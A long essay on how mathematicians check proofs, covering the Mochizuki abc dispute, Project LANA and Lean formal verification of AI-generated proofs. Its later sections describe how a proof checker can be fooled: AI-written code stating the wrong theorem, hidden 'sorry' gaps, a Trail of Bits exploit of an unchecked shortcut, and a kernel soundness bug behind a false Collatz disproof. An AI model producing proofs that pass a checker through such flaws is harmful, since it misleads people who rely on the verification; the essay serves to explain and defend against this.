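Thurston described how his own work was checked in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. In the 1970s he proved that a large class of three-dimensional spaces have a particular kind of geometry, using ideas that few topologists knew. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminar participants wrote back that they had spent three weeks working out a single section. At a workshop in 1980 he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and the reverse was true of other parts. Thurston believed that mathematicians are "not very good in checking formal correctness" but good at noticing where an argument might be weak.

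Thurston had a personal stake in this view. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he never fully published the proof, and that he wrote the essay after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that he had moved the discussion away from "truth in advertising" and from the goal of a proof in the written record. Their objection is strong for later readers, because someone who takes up the subject after the experts have gone has only the documents and can't ask Thurston to fill in a step, as his listeners could.

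Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture shows what rewriting can add. The conjecture says that a finite three-dimensional space without an edge must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 2002 and 2003, Perelman posted three papers, totaling 68 pages, in which he claimed to prove it and a more general conjecture by Thurston. He lectured on the proof in the United States and answered questions, but he left many steps to the reader and never submitted the papers to a journal.

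Three pairs of mathematicians each wrote out the details of Perelman's proof in hundreds of pages: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of them could be fixed with Perelman's own methods. The three versions were not entirely independent, since Cao and Zhu later acknowledged that they had taken some material from Kleiner and Lott's notes. Writing out the details was still a much harder test than refereeing, because the mathematicians had to fill in missing arguments and could not skip them.

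### Agreeing on a mistake

A social process can also lead a community to agree on something false. De Millo and colleagues knew this, and mention Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. They also describe an American and a Japanese group whose results about the same topological object contradicted each other. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third team had supported the American result.

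Kempe's theorem turned out to be true, but one that the knot theorist C. N. Little published in 1899 was false. It concerned drawings of knots with as few crossings as possible. Little claimed that if each crossing is counted as +1 or −1 according to its direction, two such drawings of the same knot always have the same total. In the 1970s Kenneth Perko, a New York lawyer who had studied knot theory, showed that two ten-crossing knots listed separately in the standard tables were the same knot, although their drawings had different totals. The false theorem and the duplicate entry had lasted about 75 years. John Conway had corrected other mistakes of Little's in a new table in 1970, but he kept the duplicate.

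Reuse did not expose the error for a long time. Anyone who looked for a property that distinguished the two knots would have failed, but the same can happen when two knots are different and hard to tell apart.

Trust can make such mistakes last longer. In a survey of 118 mathematicians that Weber and colleagues describe, 72% agreed that they often believe a proof is correct because a journal has published it, and 83% agreed that they are often very confident in a published proof because they trust its author. The 54 referees in the other survey were more divided, with 39% saying that trust in an author often makes them very confident in a manuscript and 41% disagreeing.

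Experiments also suggest that knowing who wrote an argument can affect how mathematicians judge it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked mathematicians to rate an informal argument from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood. Those who knew who had written it rated it about 17 points higher out of 100 than those who did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers used actual proofs, perhaps because those proofs were simple.

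### When the readers grow old

Wiles, Perelman and Deolalikar all worked on problems so famous that experts were willing to drop other work to read their claimed proofs. Their main ideas were also clear enough for specialists to see where the difficulty lay. Wiles and Perelman answered questions, and when Perelman stopped, others understood enough to continue without him. Deolalikar also replied, but did not resolve the objections. In every case, several people could check the work without relying on the author's judgement. Fame alone would not have been enough, since Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was just as famous and most number theorists could not follow it.

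A proof can also lose these advantages over time. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Weber and colleagues cite an estimate that a complete proof takes more than 10,000 pages, which about a hundred mathematicians wrote over several decades. Greiffenhagen quotes the historian Alma Steingart, who found that much of the work circulated through "personal, often informal, communication" instead of published proofs. In her account, the whole community had to act as a "sieve" that separated local errors from serious ones.

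Specialists missed a large gap in the classification of finite simple groups. In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the project, announced that the classification was complete. But the part about "quasithin" groups depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. By then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for about twenty years without a complete proof. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that earlier authors had left out because of a miscalculation about one of the 26 exceptions, known as sporadic groups.

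Aschbacher was sure that the full proof still contained undetected errors, yet he considered the theorem proved. His reasoning was that almost any single error would be easy to correct. That is plausible, but with so many pages the "almost" matters. Suppose the proof has an error every ten pages, or 1,000 in all, and each has one chance in 10,000 of being beyond repair. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is beyond repair is

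1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

These numbers are invented, and other evidence supports the theorem, since mathematicians have used it for decades without finding a missing group. But the calculation shows why confidence in each part of a very long proof does not justify the same confidence in the whole.

Fewer and fewer people are able to repair such errors. Thurston saw this happen in the theory of foliations, where he had worked earlier. He had proved its main theorems in papers that assumed a lot of background, and graduate students stopped entering the field. By 1994 he thought few people understood what experts had known at the field's height. The classification had a similar problem on a larger scale, because once it was complete, young mathematicians had little reason to learn its methods.

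The group theorists set out to preserve the argument by writing the proof again, though formalization offered another way in 2026. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon planned a "second-generation" proof of about 5,000 pages that would collect the argument in one place and simplify it. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. Lyons and Solomon carried on into their seventies, and a younger group theorist, Inna Capdeboscq, joined them for later volumes. The new version is much easier to check than hundreds of scattered papers. But most of its authors also worked on the original proof, so it is a less independent check than Perelman's proof received from its readers.

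## What happens when specialists cannot agree?

Mathematicians who disagree about a step in a proof usually settle the matter quickly. A reader commenting on Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025) recalled pointing out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over a decade. The authors typically thought for a couple of days that the reader had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap and spent a couple of months trying to fill it. But Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University and his critics have been arguing since 2018 about whether anything is wrong with one step in his claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

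### Adding and multiplying

The conjecture concerns equations *a* + *b* = *c* between positive whole numbers with no common factor. Multiply together the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, using each prime once, and call the result *d*. Usually *d* is larger than *c*. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so *d* is 210. But 3 + 125 = 128 involves only 2, 3 and 5, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so *d* is only 30. The conjecture limits how often this can happen. For every number ε greater than 0, only finitely many of these equations satisfy

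*c* > *d*^(1+ε).

With ε = 0.4, the right-hand side for 3 + 125 = 128 is about 117, so this equation is one of the exceptions. With ε = 0.5 it is about 164, and the equation is no longer an exception.

Number theorists care about the conjecture mainly because it would imply many other results. Mochizuki worked on it alone for years and in August 2012 released his papers, which used a method he called "inter-universal Teichmüller theory", or IUT. *IUT 理论与数学上的美感* (Mochizuki, 2024), his preface to a popular book on the theory, describes IUT as a machine that takes apart the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and rebuilds them in slightly altered form. The purpose is to learn how the two operations constrain each other.

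*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture that uses two copies of the whole numbers and matches each number in the second copy with its *N*th power in the first. If *N* is 3, then 2 matches 8 and 3 matches 27. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. The product 2 × 3 = 6 matches 8 × 27 = 216, which is 6³, but the sum 2 + 3 = 5 matches 5³ = 125, while 8 + 27 is only 35.

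The matching also multiplies the logarithm of every number, which Mochizuki calls its "height", by *N*. Suppose someone could still describe both copies inside one common structure, and could show there that the height *h* had hardly changed, with an error of at most *C*. Then

*Nh* ≤ *h* + *C*, and so *h* ≤ *C*/(*N* − 1),

which means that the height could never exceed a fixed bound. This can't work for the whole numbers themselves, because they can be as large as one likes. Mochizuki says that his theory makes it work for the heights of certain elliptic curves, which are curves given by cubic equations. Number theorists have known for decades that a suitable inequality for elliptic curves would imply the abc conjecture.

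### The Oxford workshop

Specialists who tried to read Mochizuki's papers soon gave up. *Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop by Brian Conrad* (2015) describes many new terms with no examples nearby, and references to earlier papers that were just as unfamiliar. Much of that earlier material turned out to be unnecessary, but a reader working alone could not easily have known this. Mochizuki answered emails and received visitors in Kyoto, but preferred not to travel to lecture on the proof.

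The theory also had no easier special case for readers to test. Wiles's methods, by contrast, had given striking results even for restricted classes of elliptic curves. When someone asked Mochizuki whether a weaker form of his method would give a weaker inequality, he said he knew of no weaker form that would. Readers could not test the argument on equations like 3 + 125 = 128 either, because it takes place in much larger number systems.

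In December 2015 the Clay Mathematics Institute and Oxford University held a workshop to help experts from neighbouring fields find the main ideas in Mochizuki's work. Andrew Wiles attended, as did Gerd Faltings, Mochizuki's doctoral supervisor. The first days went reasonably well. Kiran Kedlaya explained how to express the important quantity attached to an elliptic curve in Mochizuki's new language. The last two days dealt with the 2012 papers, and according to Conrad everyone who did not already know them got "totally lost". Speakers repeatedly told the audience to consider two copies of the same object with different labels. When listeners asked, more than once, for an interesting example in which the labels mattered, they never got one that satisfied them.

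The speakers several times showed lists of how many hours people had spent learning the theory. Conrad thought this irrelevant because it takes ideas to convince mathematicians. He thought those who understood the theory were mainly responsible for explaining it better, and that they could, because other specialists had explained theories of comparable size. For example, the full details of Peter Scholze's theory of perfectoid spaces are "staggeringly large", but short surveys and lectures that got to the point appeared soon after he announced it.

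### From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The question about labelled copies became the centre of the dispute. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. Scholze and Stix concluded that it breaks down in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Roughly, the theorem provides an algorithm for describing data from one copy in terms that both copies share, up to some ambiguity. The corollary uses this description to compare sizes on the two sides of the matching, and the bound on heights follows from that comparison.

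Two sizes can only be compared on a common scale. Scholze and Stix therefore identified the different copies of the same object with one another and tracked what happened to the numbers. In the simplified picture, they object that the factor *N* then either disappears or has to be absorbed by the error *C*. If *C* must be as large as (*N* − 1)*h*, the inequality becomes *Nh* ≤ *Nh*, which is true for any *h* and so puts no bound on it.

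James Douglas Boyd interviewed Mochizuki at length and came to share these concerns. In the comments on Woit's post, he compared the theory to a faulty line of code split between two computers, so that neither shows an error. In his analogy, Scholze and Stix ran the whole line on one computer, and the error appeared immediately.

Mochizuki agrees that the simplified version leads nowhere, but says that it is not his theory. Without the labels, matching 2 with 8 would become the statement that 2 equals 8, so naturally nothing useful comes out. His best point is probably that Scholze and Stix never prove that their version is equivalent to the original in the relevant respect, or even state precisely how the two are related (Mochizuki, 2025, *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*). They only express confidence that restoring the details would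 change nothing. He adds that they have refused his offers of further discussion.

This is a fair complaint, since a simplification may leave out the details that make an argument work. Scholze and Stix wrote that their most drastic simplifications were "inessential to the point we are making", and that Mochizuki had not been able to convince them otherwise during the week. But if an identification does invalidate the proof, the author should be able to name it and show which later step needs the distinction. A commenter on Woit's *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* (2018) observed that such a rebuttal could be very short, whereas Mochizuki's reply ran to 41 pages. A number theorist who had spent about six hours on the documents added that Mochizuki never addressed the main issue in his reply. Scholze and Stix had distinguished between "concrete" and "abstract" versions of the objects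 whose sizes the corollary compares, and Mochizuki used neither word in that sense in his reply.

Mochizuki also accused his critics of "profound ignorance" of material taught to advanced undergraduates. The number theorist agreed that the remark Mochizuki was mocking was a bit silly, but said that Scholze and Stix could have deleted it without affecting their objection.

The critics have made two claims of different strength. The title of their manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, is true as long as Mochizuki has not justified the step. In 2020 Scholze went further and wrote that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". Mochizuki's complaint about the missing proof of equivalence is a good answer to the stronger claim but not to the weaker one, because a reader can point out that a step lacks justification without proving anything.

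Kedlaya now rejects the stronger claim. In ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), he says he talked to experts and found that a miscommunication had caused the apparent inconsistency. He concluded only that the proof's status was unresolved.

### Publication and Joshi's alternative

Woit, a Columbia mathematician, compared the 2018 documents to a referee's report and an author's response, and could not see how an editor who had read them could accept the proof. The European Mathematical Society's press nevertheless published the four papers in March 2021, in the journal of Mochizuki's own institute. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (2021), Woit described the remaining supporters as "a small circle of die-hards based in Kyoto and Nottingham".

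Mochizuki points out that his papers have passed peer review and the Scholze–Stix manuscript has not. He also says that mathematicians have verified the theory "countless times", and in 2018 he cited his supporter Ivan Fesenko's estimate of at least 30 verifications. But most of the verifiers learned the theory from Mochizuki or from each other, so they may all have accepted the same unexplained step. Larger audiences have missed errors too. The commenter who wanted a short rebuttal recalled that mathematicians had discussed Vladimir Voevodsky's proof of the Milnor conjecture in seminars around the world for six years before Pierre Deligne found an incorrect lemma in it.

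Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has declared that both sides were wrong. His *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that the proof needs many different versions of arithmetic, which Mochizuki calls "arithmetic holomorphic structures", on the same number system. In Joshi's view, Mochizuki asserted without proof that these exist, while Scholze and Stix wrongly inferred that they cannot. Joshi says that his own papers construct them and, together with Mochizuki's, prove the abc conjecture.

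Mochizuki and Scholze, who are on opposite sides of the dispute, both disagree with Joshi. Mochizuki compared Joshi's preprints to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot. Woit reported that all the experts he had asked were pessimistic. He saw no point in non-experts discussing Joshi's proof until another expert had gone through it, found it convincing and could explain it to others.

Joshi's work does add some evidence on the narrower question of whether Mochizuki's papers contain a complete proof. He agrees with Scholze and Stix that the proof is incomplete, though he rejects everything else they assert. Since he reached that conclusion by different reasoning, he is unlikely to be repeating any mistake of theirs. But he also has a reason to see a gap, because his own papers would matter much less without one.

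### Project LANA

The most thorough attempt to resolve the dispute is Project LANA, which ZEN University, an online university in Japan, announced on 31 March 2026. Its members had been working in earnest since September 2024. They want to formalize anabelian geometry, the study of how much of a geometric object one can recover from its symmetries. They also want to use Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, to check Mochizuki's theory, which draws on this field.

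The team seems very well suited to this work. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz had led the group that formalized a difficult theorem of Scholze's in a year and a half, and Topaz also works in anabelian geometry. Kedlaya joined them. Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, took on explaining the theory to the others. He had impressed Conrad in Oxford by correcting speakers' errors on the spot. The leader, Fumiharu Kato, had run a small seminar with Mochizuki on the theory's early ideas in 2005 and later wrote the popular book for which Mochizuki wrote the preface.

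After more than a year of discussions and "bootcamps" in four countries, the group was stuck between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Topaz said they had approached the point from several directions and could now state it precisely enough for Lean, but could not get past it. Hoshi regretted that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall", and blamed his own teaching.

Mochizuki gave a more optimistic account of his own formalization work in April 2026. He considers the theory's logic "rather simple", so he sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate the theory and only secondarily as a way to check it. His plan has five stages, starting with the disputed step. So far his group has written "skeletal" code for the last part of that step, which he calls "3.11.5 ⟹ 3.12" (the original papers have no 3.11.5). He says the code records the logic of this part in a way nobody can deny,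 but needs more detail before he can release it.

Even a finished version of this code might not settle much. Mochizuki reorganises the theory into "blackboxes", and the code for a particular step assumes that their contents are correct. Lean could confirm that the corollary follows from 3.11.5, but critics would want to know whether the difficulty had moved into 3.11.5 or into one of the boxes. They can't check this until he publishes the code.

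LANA's interim report followed on 17 July. Project LANA (2026) traces the problem to the "q-pilot", an object built from the elliptic curve's own data. Mochizuki's argument requires two ways of handling this object to agree: starting directly from those data, and reconstructing them with his algorithm. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), his papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the q-pilot's size are "tautologically equivalent", or how one of the algorithm's several possible outputs is identified with the data that the input determines.

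Many of the members find the derivation unclear for these reasons. The project does not rule out a gap, but it is suspending judgment because the members may not yet understand the theory deeply enough. It appears to have published no verdict since.

Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026) is less cautious, concluding from the report and the press conference that the team had found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had said there was one. That goes beyond what the project has reported, but the project's difficulties do count against Mochizuki, because nobody can accuse this team of hostility or of refusing to study the theory. If his papers fully justified the step, specialists taught by one of his closest colleagues could probably have written the justification down by now.

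### Chow's asymmetry

Computer verification could settle the dispute if Mochizuki's proof is correct, but probably not if it is flawed, as the mathematician Timothy Chow explained in a comment on Woit's 2025 post. If the proof is correct, anyone who understands it and knows the proof assistant Lean can turn it into a formal proof of the abc conjecture, which would end the main controversy. If it has a gap that nobody can fill, the formalizers will fail, but Mochizuki can always say that they were incompetent or that Lean was inadequate, because no software can show that a text lacks the key ideas of a proof for someone clever enough to understand it. A formal disproof of the conjecture would refute him, but Chow doubted that anyone thinks one exists.

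Chow is right about logical proof, but a formal proof of the abc conjecture would vindicate Mochizuki only if it followed his argument. If someone proved the conjecture by other means, the dispute about Corollary 3.12 would remain unresolved.

The other complication makes things harder for the author. Formalizers can ask him to approve a formal statement of the disputed step before they try to prove it. If they then found a counterexample, he could no longer say they had misunderstood him. LANA is moving in this direction. It plans to put the remaining points into a form that can be translated into Lean while it continues its discussions with Mochizuki. But Chow's asymmetry would remain if nobody could prove or disprove the step.

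A failed attempt to formalize the step is also evidence that the written argument is incomplete, though not proof. Suppose a capable team with the author's help would have an 80% chance of formalizing the step if the argument were complete, and a 5% chance if it were not, since the team might still repair it. Failure would then have a probability of 20% in the first case and 95% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or about 0.2. Someone who began 50% confident that the argument was complete would end up about 17% confident. These figures are invented, and LANA has not finished, but each serious attempt that fails should lower confidence further.

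Chow proposed that someone offer several million dollars for a formal proof. Either someone would produce the proof, or its absence after so much money and effort would eventually convince even non-mathematicians that there was none. In 2025 he was pessimistic because nobody on Mochizuki's side seemed to consider formalization feasible and worthwhile. That has changed, and Mochizuki now expects that his own group will most probably have to write the basic code for the first two stages. Taking on more of the work leaves him less able to blame other people if it fails.

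It has also become harder to blame the software when an attempt to formalize a proof fails, now that Anthropic has produced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But specialists had long agreed on how to prove that theorem. If an AI system got stuck on Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki could still say that it had misread his work, just as he says of Scholze and Stix.

### Who has to convince whom?

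Mathematicians normally avoid this stalemate by placing the burden of proof on the person who claims a theorem. O'Neil applied this rule to Mochizuki within three months of his announcement, and Woit and Conrad have taken much the same view. Nobody then has to show that the written argument cannot be repaired. The abc conjecture stays a conjecture until Mochizuki, or someone who understands his argument, has convinced other specialists.

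Mochizuki appeals to the burden of proof too, but places it on his critics. He quotes the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce new theorems only if they believe they can supply full details promptly. He argues that Scholze and Stix must therefore prove that their simplification is legitimate. They do need to prove their claim that nothing like his method can work. But even if they withdrew that claim, he would still have to explain the disputed step.

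The rule's drawback is that it lets experts ignore a correct proof that is hard to read. Mochizuki describes a vicious circle in which nobody will study the papers without some confidence that they are right, and nobody can gain that confidence without studying them. This was a reasonable defence in 2015, when hardly anyone but his associates had studied the papers at length. Fesenko was still using it in 2018, when he argued that sceptics who had not studied the theory continuously for two years should be ignored. The defence is much weaker now that the members of LANA have studied the theory for nearly that long, with Hoshi's help, and many of them still can't follow the step.

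## What does it mean that a computer has checked a proof?

When mathematicians say that a computer has checked a proof, they usually mean that a proof assistant has accepted every step. Project LANA aims to do this for the disputed step in Mochizuki's argument. If it succeeds, nobody will need to choose between Mochizuki and Scholze on whether the step follows, but people will still have to judge whether the code states the right theorem and whether the software works.

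### From the statement to the kernel

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person first writes the theorem as code. This *formal statement* can use definitions from *Mathlib*, Lean's shared library. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. The person then writes the proof, usually with short commands called *tactics* instead of every logical step. Tactics simplify an equation or split an argument into cases, and Lean expands them into a complete proof that uses only the basic rules of its logic. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, then checks the complete proof and accepts or rejects it.

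Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every object has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory in 1903, two years after he found a contradiction in the idea of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In type theory, defining such a set is a syntax error.

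The separate kernel greatly reduces how much software has to be right. If a tactic has a bug, or an AI system makes up a step, the complete proof will break a rule somewhere and the kernel should reject it. So a reader who relies on a formal proof of several million lines has to trust only the few thousand lines of the kernel. The reader does not have to trust the theorems in Mathlib, because the kernel has checked those too. But a kernel cannot check whether the code for "continuous function" describes what mathematicians mean by the term, so people review Mathlib's definitions.

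Every chain of proofs eventually rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Its three standard axioms make equivalent statements equal, allow picking an object from any collection that isn't empty, and allow treating objects as equal once a definition has grouped them together.

These rules could in principle contradict each other. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory plus an extra assumption is consistent. The assumption is that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinity. But two systems can be consistent under the same conditions and still prove different theorems. Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) proves that the two systems have exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and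 sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem and the abc conjecture can be written in this language. A mathematician who accepts set theory with the extra assumption therefore has no reason to distrust Lean's logic on such questions.

### Scholze's doubts

Lean has settled at least one case in which a mathematician doubted his own proof. In July 2019 Peter Scholze was working with Dustin Clausen on "condensed mathematics", a new foundation for topology. They needed a theorem showing that real functional analysis, which studies spaces of functions, would still work on this foundation. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, Scholze worked on the proof in his head from Monday to Thursday, writing almost nothing down, until only one piece was missing. He was "completely hungover" on Friday but finished the proof that day because he did not think he could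 rebuild the argument in his head after the weekend.

Scholze wrote the proof down in November but was still not sure of it, because it had so many interacting quantities that he found it hard to know how changing one would affect the others. A year later he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a well-known advocate of Lean, whether Lean could check it. Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the work, feared he would spend two years on it and then hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it, so he asked Scholze to explain publicly why the check mattered. In December 2020 Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog that this might be his most important theorem so far, adding "Better be sure it's correct", and admitted to "some small lingering doubts".

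The project was called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Commelin first wrote the formal statement, then broke the proof into smaller results and posted them on a discussion board, where mathematicians picked the ones closest to their own fields. About a dozen people contributed. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, spent a week on one lemma. Scholze was always available to answer questions. On 29 May 2021 Lean accepted the part Scholze had been least sure of, and the team finished the rest about a year later. A presentation from Lean (2026) reports that the proof needed only minor corrections and that the team had verified and simplified it "without fully understanding the proof".

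Commelin's imagined critics would have been right about the theorem, but they would have been relying on Scholze's evidence, which he himself did not think was good enough. The formal proof removed that weakness for him and for everyone who depended on him. Scholze could also answer the team's questions in terms they understood, an advantage that LANA lacks.

### Does the code state the right theorem?

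In 2019, people who formalized a proof usually knew what was in their code. AI systems now write much of it, and often nobody has read it. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) explains how to interpret the claim that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. He disagrees both with people who think that any paper with Lean code must be right and with people who think the code means little because Lean has had bugs. He would first ask four things: does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper, does the code build without errors, does it really contain a proof of that statement, and does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's official kernel? Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes these four questions in full.

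Buzzard illustrates the risk of a mismatch with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives the counterexample 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because a false statement can be well formed, but any attempted proof of it would fail.

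Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake in two lines of code. A statement that depends on thousands of lines of definitions is much harder to check. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The proof is part of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code. The statement takes only a few lines, but the file that contains it draws on more than 250,000 lines in over 900 other files. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These definitions include the 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib.

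Reading 5,600 lines of definitions is far less work than reading the 10,000 pages of the written proof. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He thinks the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement is right.

How good that evidence is depends on the kind of mistake. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. Suppose the code described the largest exceptional group, the Monster, incorrectly, so that the real Monster was missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound proof assistant would not accept any proof of it. But if one of the list's definitions were so loose that it covered groups it shouldn't, the statement would be weaker than the real theorem and easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore good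 evidence against mistakes that make a statement too strong, like the one in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but no evidence against mistakes that make it too weak.

A conjecture lacks even this evidence, since it has no proof. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of open problems written in Lean, and someone has proposed adding the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Mathlib does not yet have the necessary definitions, so the proposed statement needs more than 10,000 lines of extra code. If some of that code is wrong, an AI system could produce a valid proof of a statement that isn't the Hodge conjecture.

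### OpenAI's October release

Lean code can be only loosely connected to the paper it accompanies, as the mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formalizations of "many of the proofs" and said more would follow. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports that the company's own notes warned that some of the results without formalizations "could have issues".

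OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 groups, roughly one for each problem. Reports give different figures for the size of the release because some count manuscripts and others count groups. In Fortnow's selection, for instance, 40 groups in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published nothing from most of the attempts.

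Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325. Elsewhere he counts 290 theorems with Lean code. He does not explain the difference, though one theorem may belong to several papers. For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it.

One example is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result in its own right, but checking it in Lean does not verify the proof of the conjecture. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It seems to him that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete and included whatever it had.

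Buzzard reported in November that nobody had yet done all his checks systematically for the release, though he had no reason to expect them to fail. Matching each file to its paper is not difficult for someone who knows both Lean and the subject, but a reader who sees a paper listed with a Lean file could easily assume that this has already been done.

The three papers OpenAI withdrew had been online for less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalization prevents such mistakes, because about 55% of the released papers had no code. Even if formalization made no difference, three unrelated errors would all fall in papers without code about 17% of the time (0.55³), and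 a single error running through all three papers would do so about 55% of the time.

### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Code that nobody has compiled has not been checked. *Did you prove it?*, a checklist on the Lean community's website, asks for a properly organised project rather than a single file, and for a build that finishes without errors. The build also has to include the file with the main theorem, because otherwise the project can compile without Lean checking the proof.

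Very large projects can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. He managed to compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because code from an unknown source could delete his files.

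Even code that compiles may not prove what it states. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof they have not finished. Blue check marks appear in the editor beside a theorem that Lean accepts, but as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, they appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result that still contains a "sorry". To find these gaps, a user can have Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. An unfinished proof shows up as an additional axiom, as does any assumption the author has added.

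Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* gives a good example of why the list of axioms matters. Researchers at the security company, who were using an AI model to review code, found that two ways of running the same text operation in Lean gave different answers for an extreme input. This was a contradiction, and because anything can be proved from a contradiction, they used it to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, complete with blue check marks. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on an optional shortcut that accepts results from compiled code without checking them in the kernel, and the list of axioms included an extra one for this shortcut. The Lean team has since fixed the problem.

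The Lean Language Reference distinguishes between "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, and "malicious" ones, which are designed to mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. Lean's users can extend its notation, so a hostile file could change what a familiar-looking statement means. For such cases the guide recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the formal statement in a separate file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and checks it again with one or more kernels. A proof that passes can still be wrong if the kernels have a fault.

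### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 someone published a proof concerning the Collatz conjecture, and it got past two kernels. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a counterexample despite extensive searches.

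On 25 July Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. It contained no "sorry". The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the apparent disproof to a *soundness bug*, a fault in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of something false, and used the bug to write a short proof of a plain contradiction. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), says his team had a fix ready an hour after the report.

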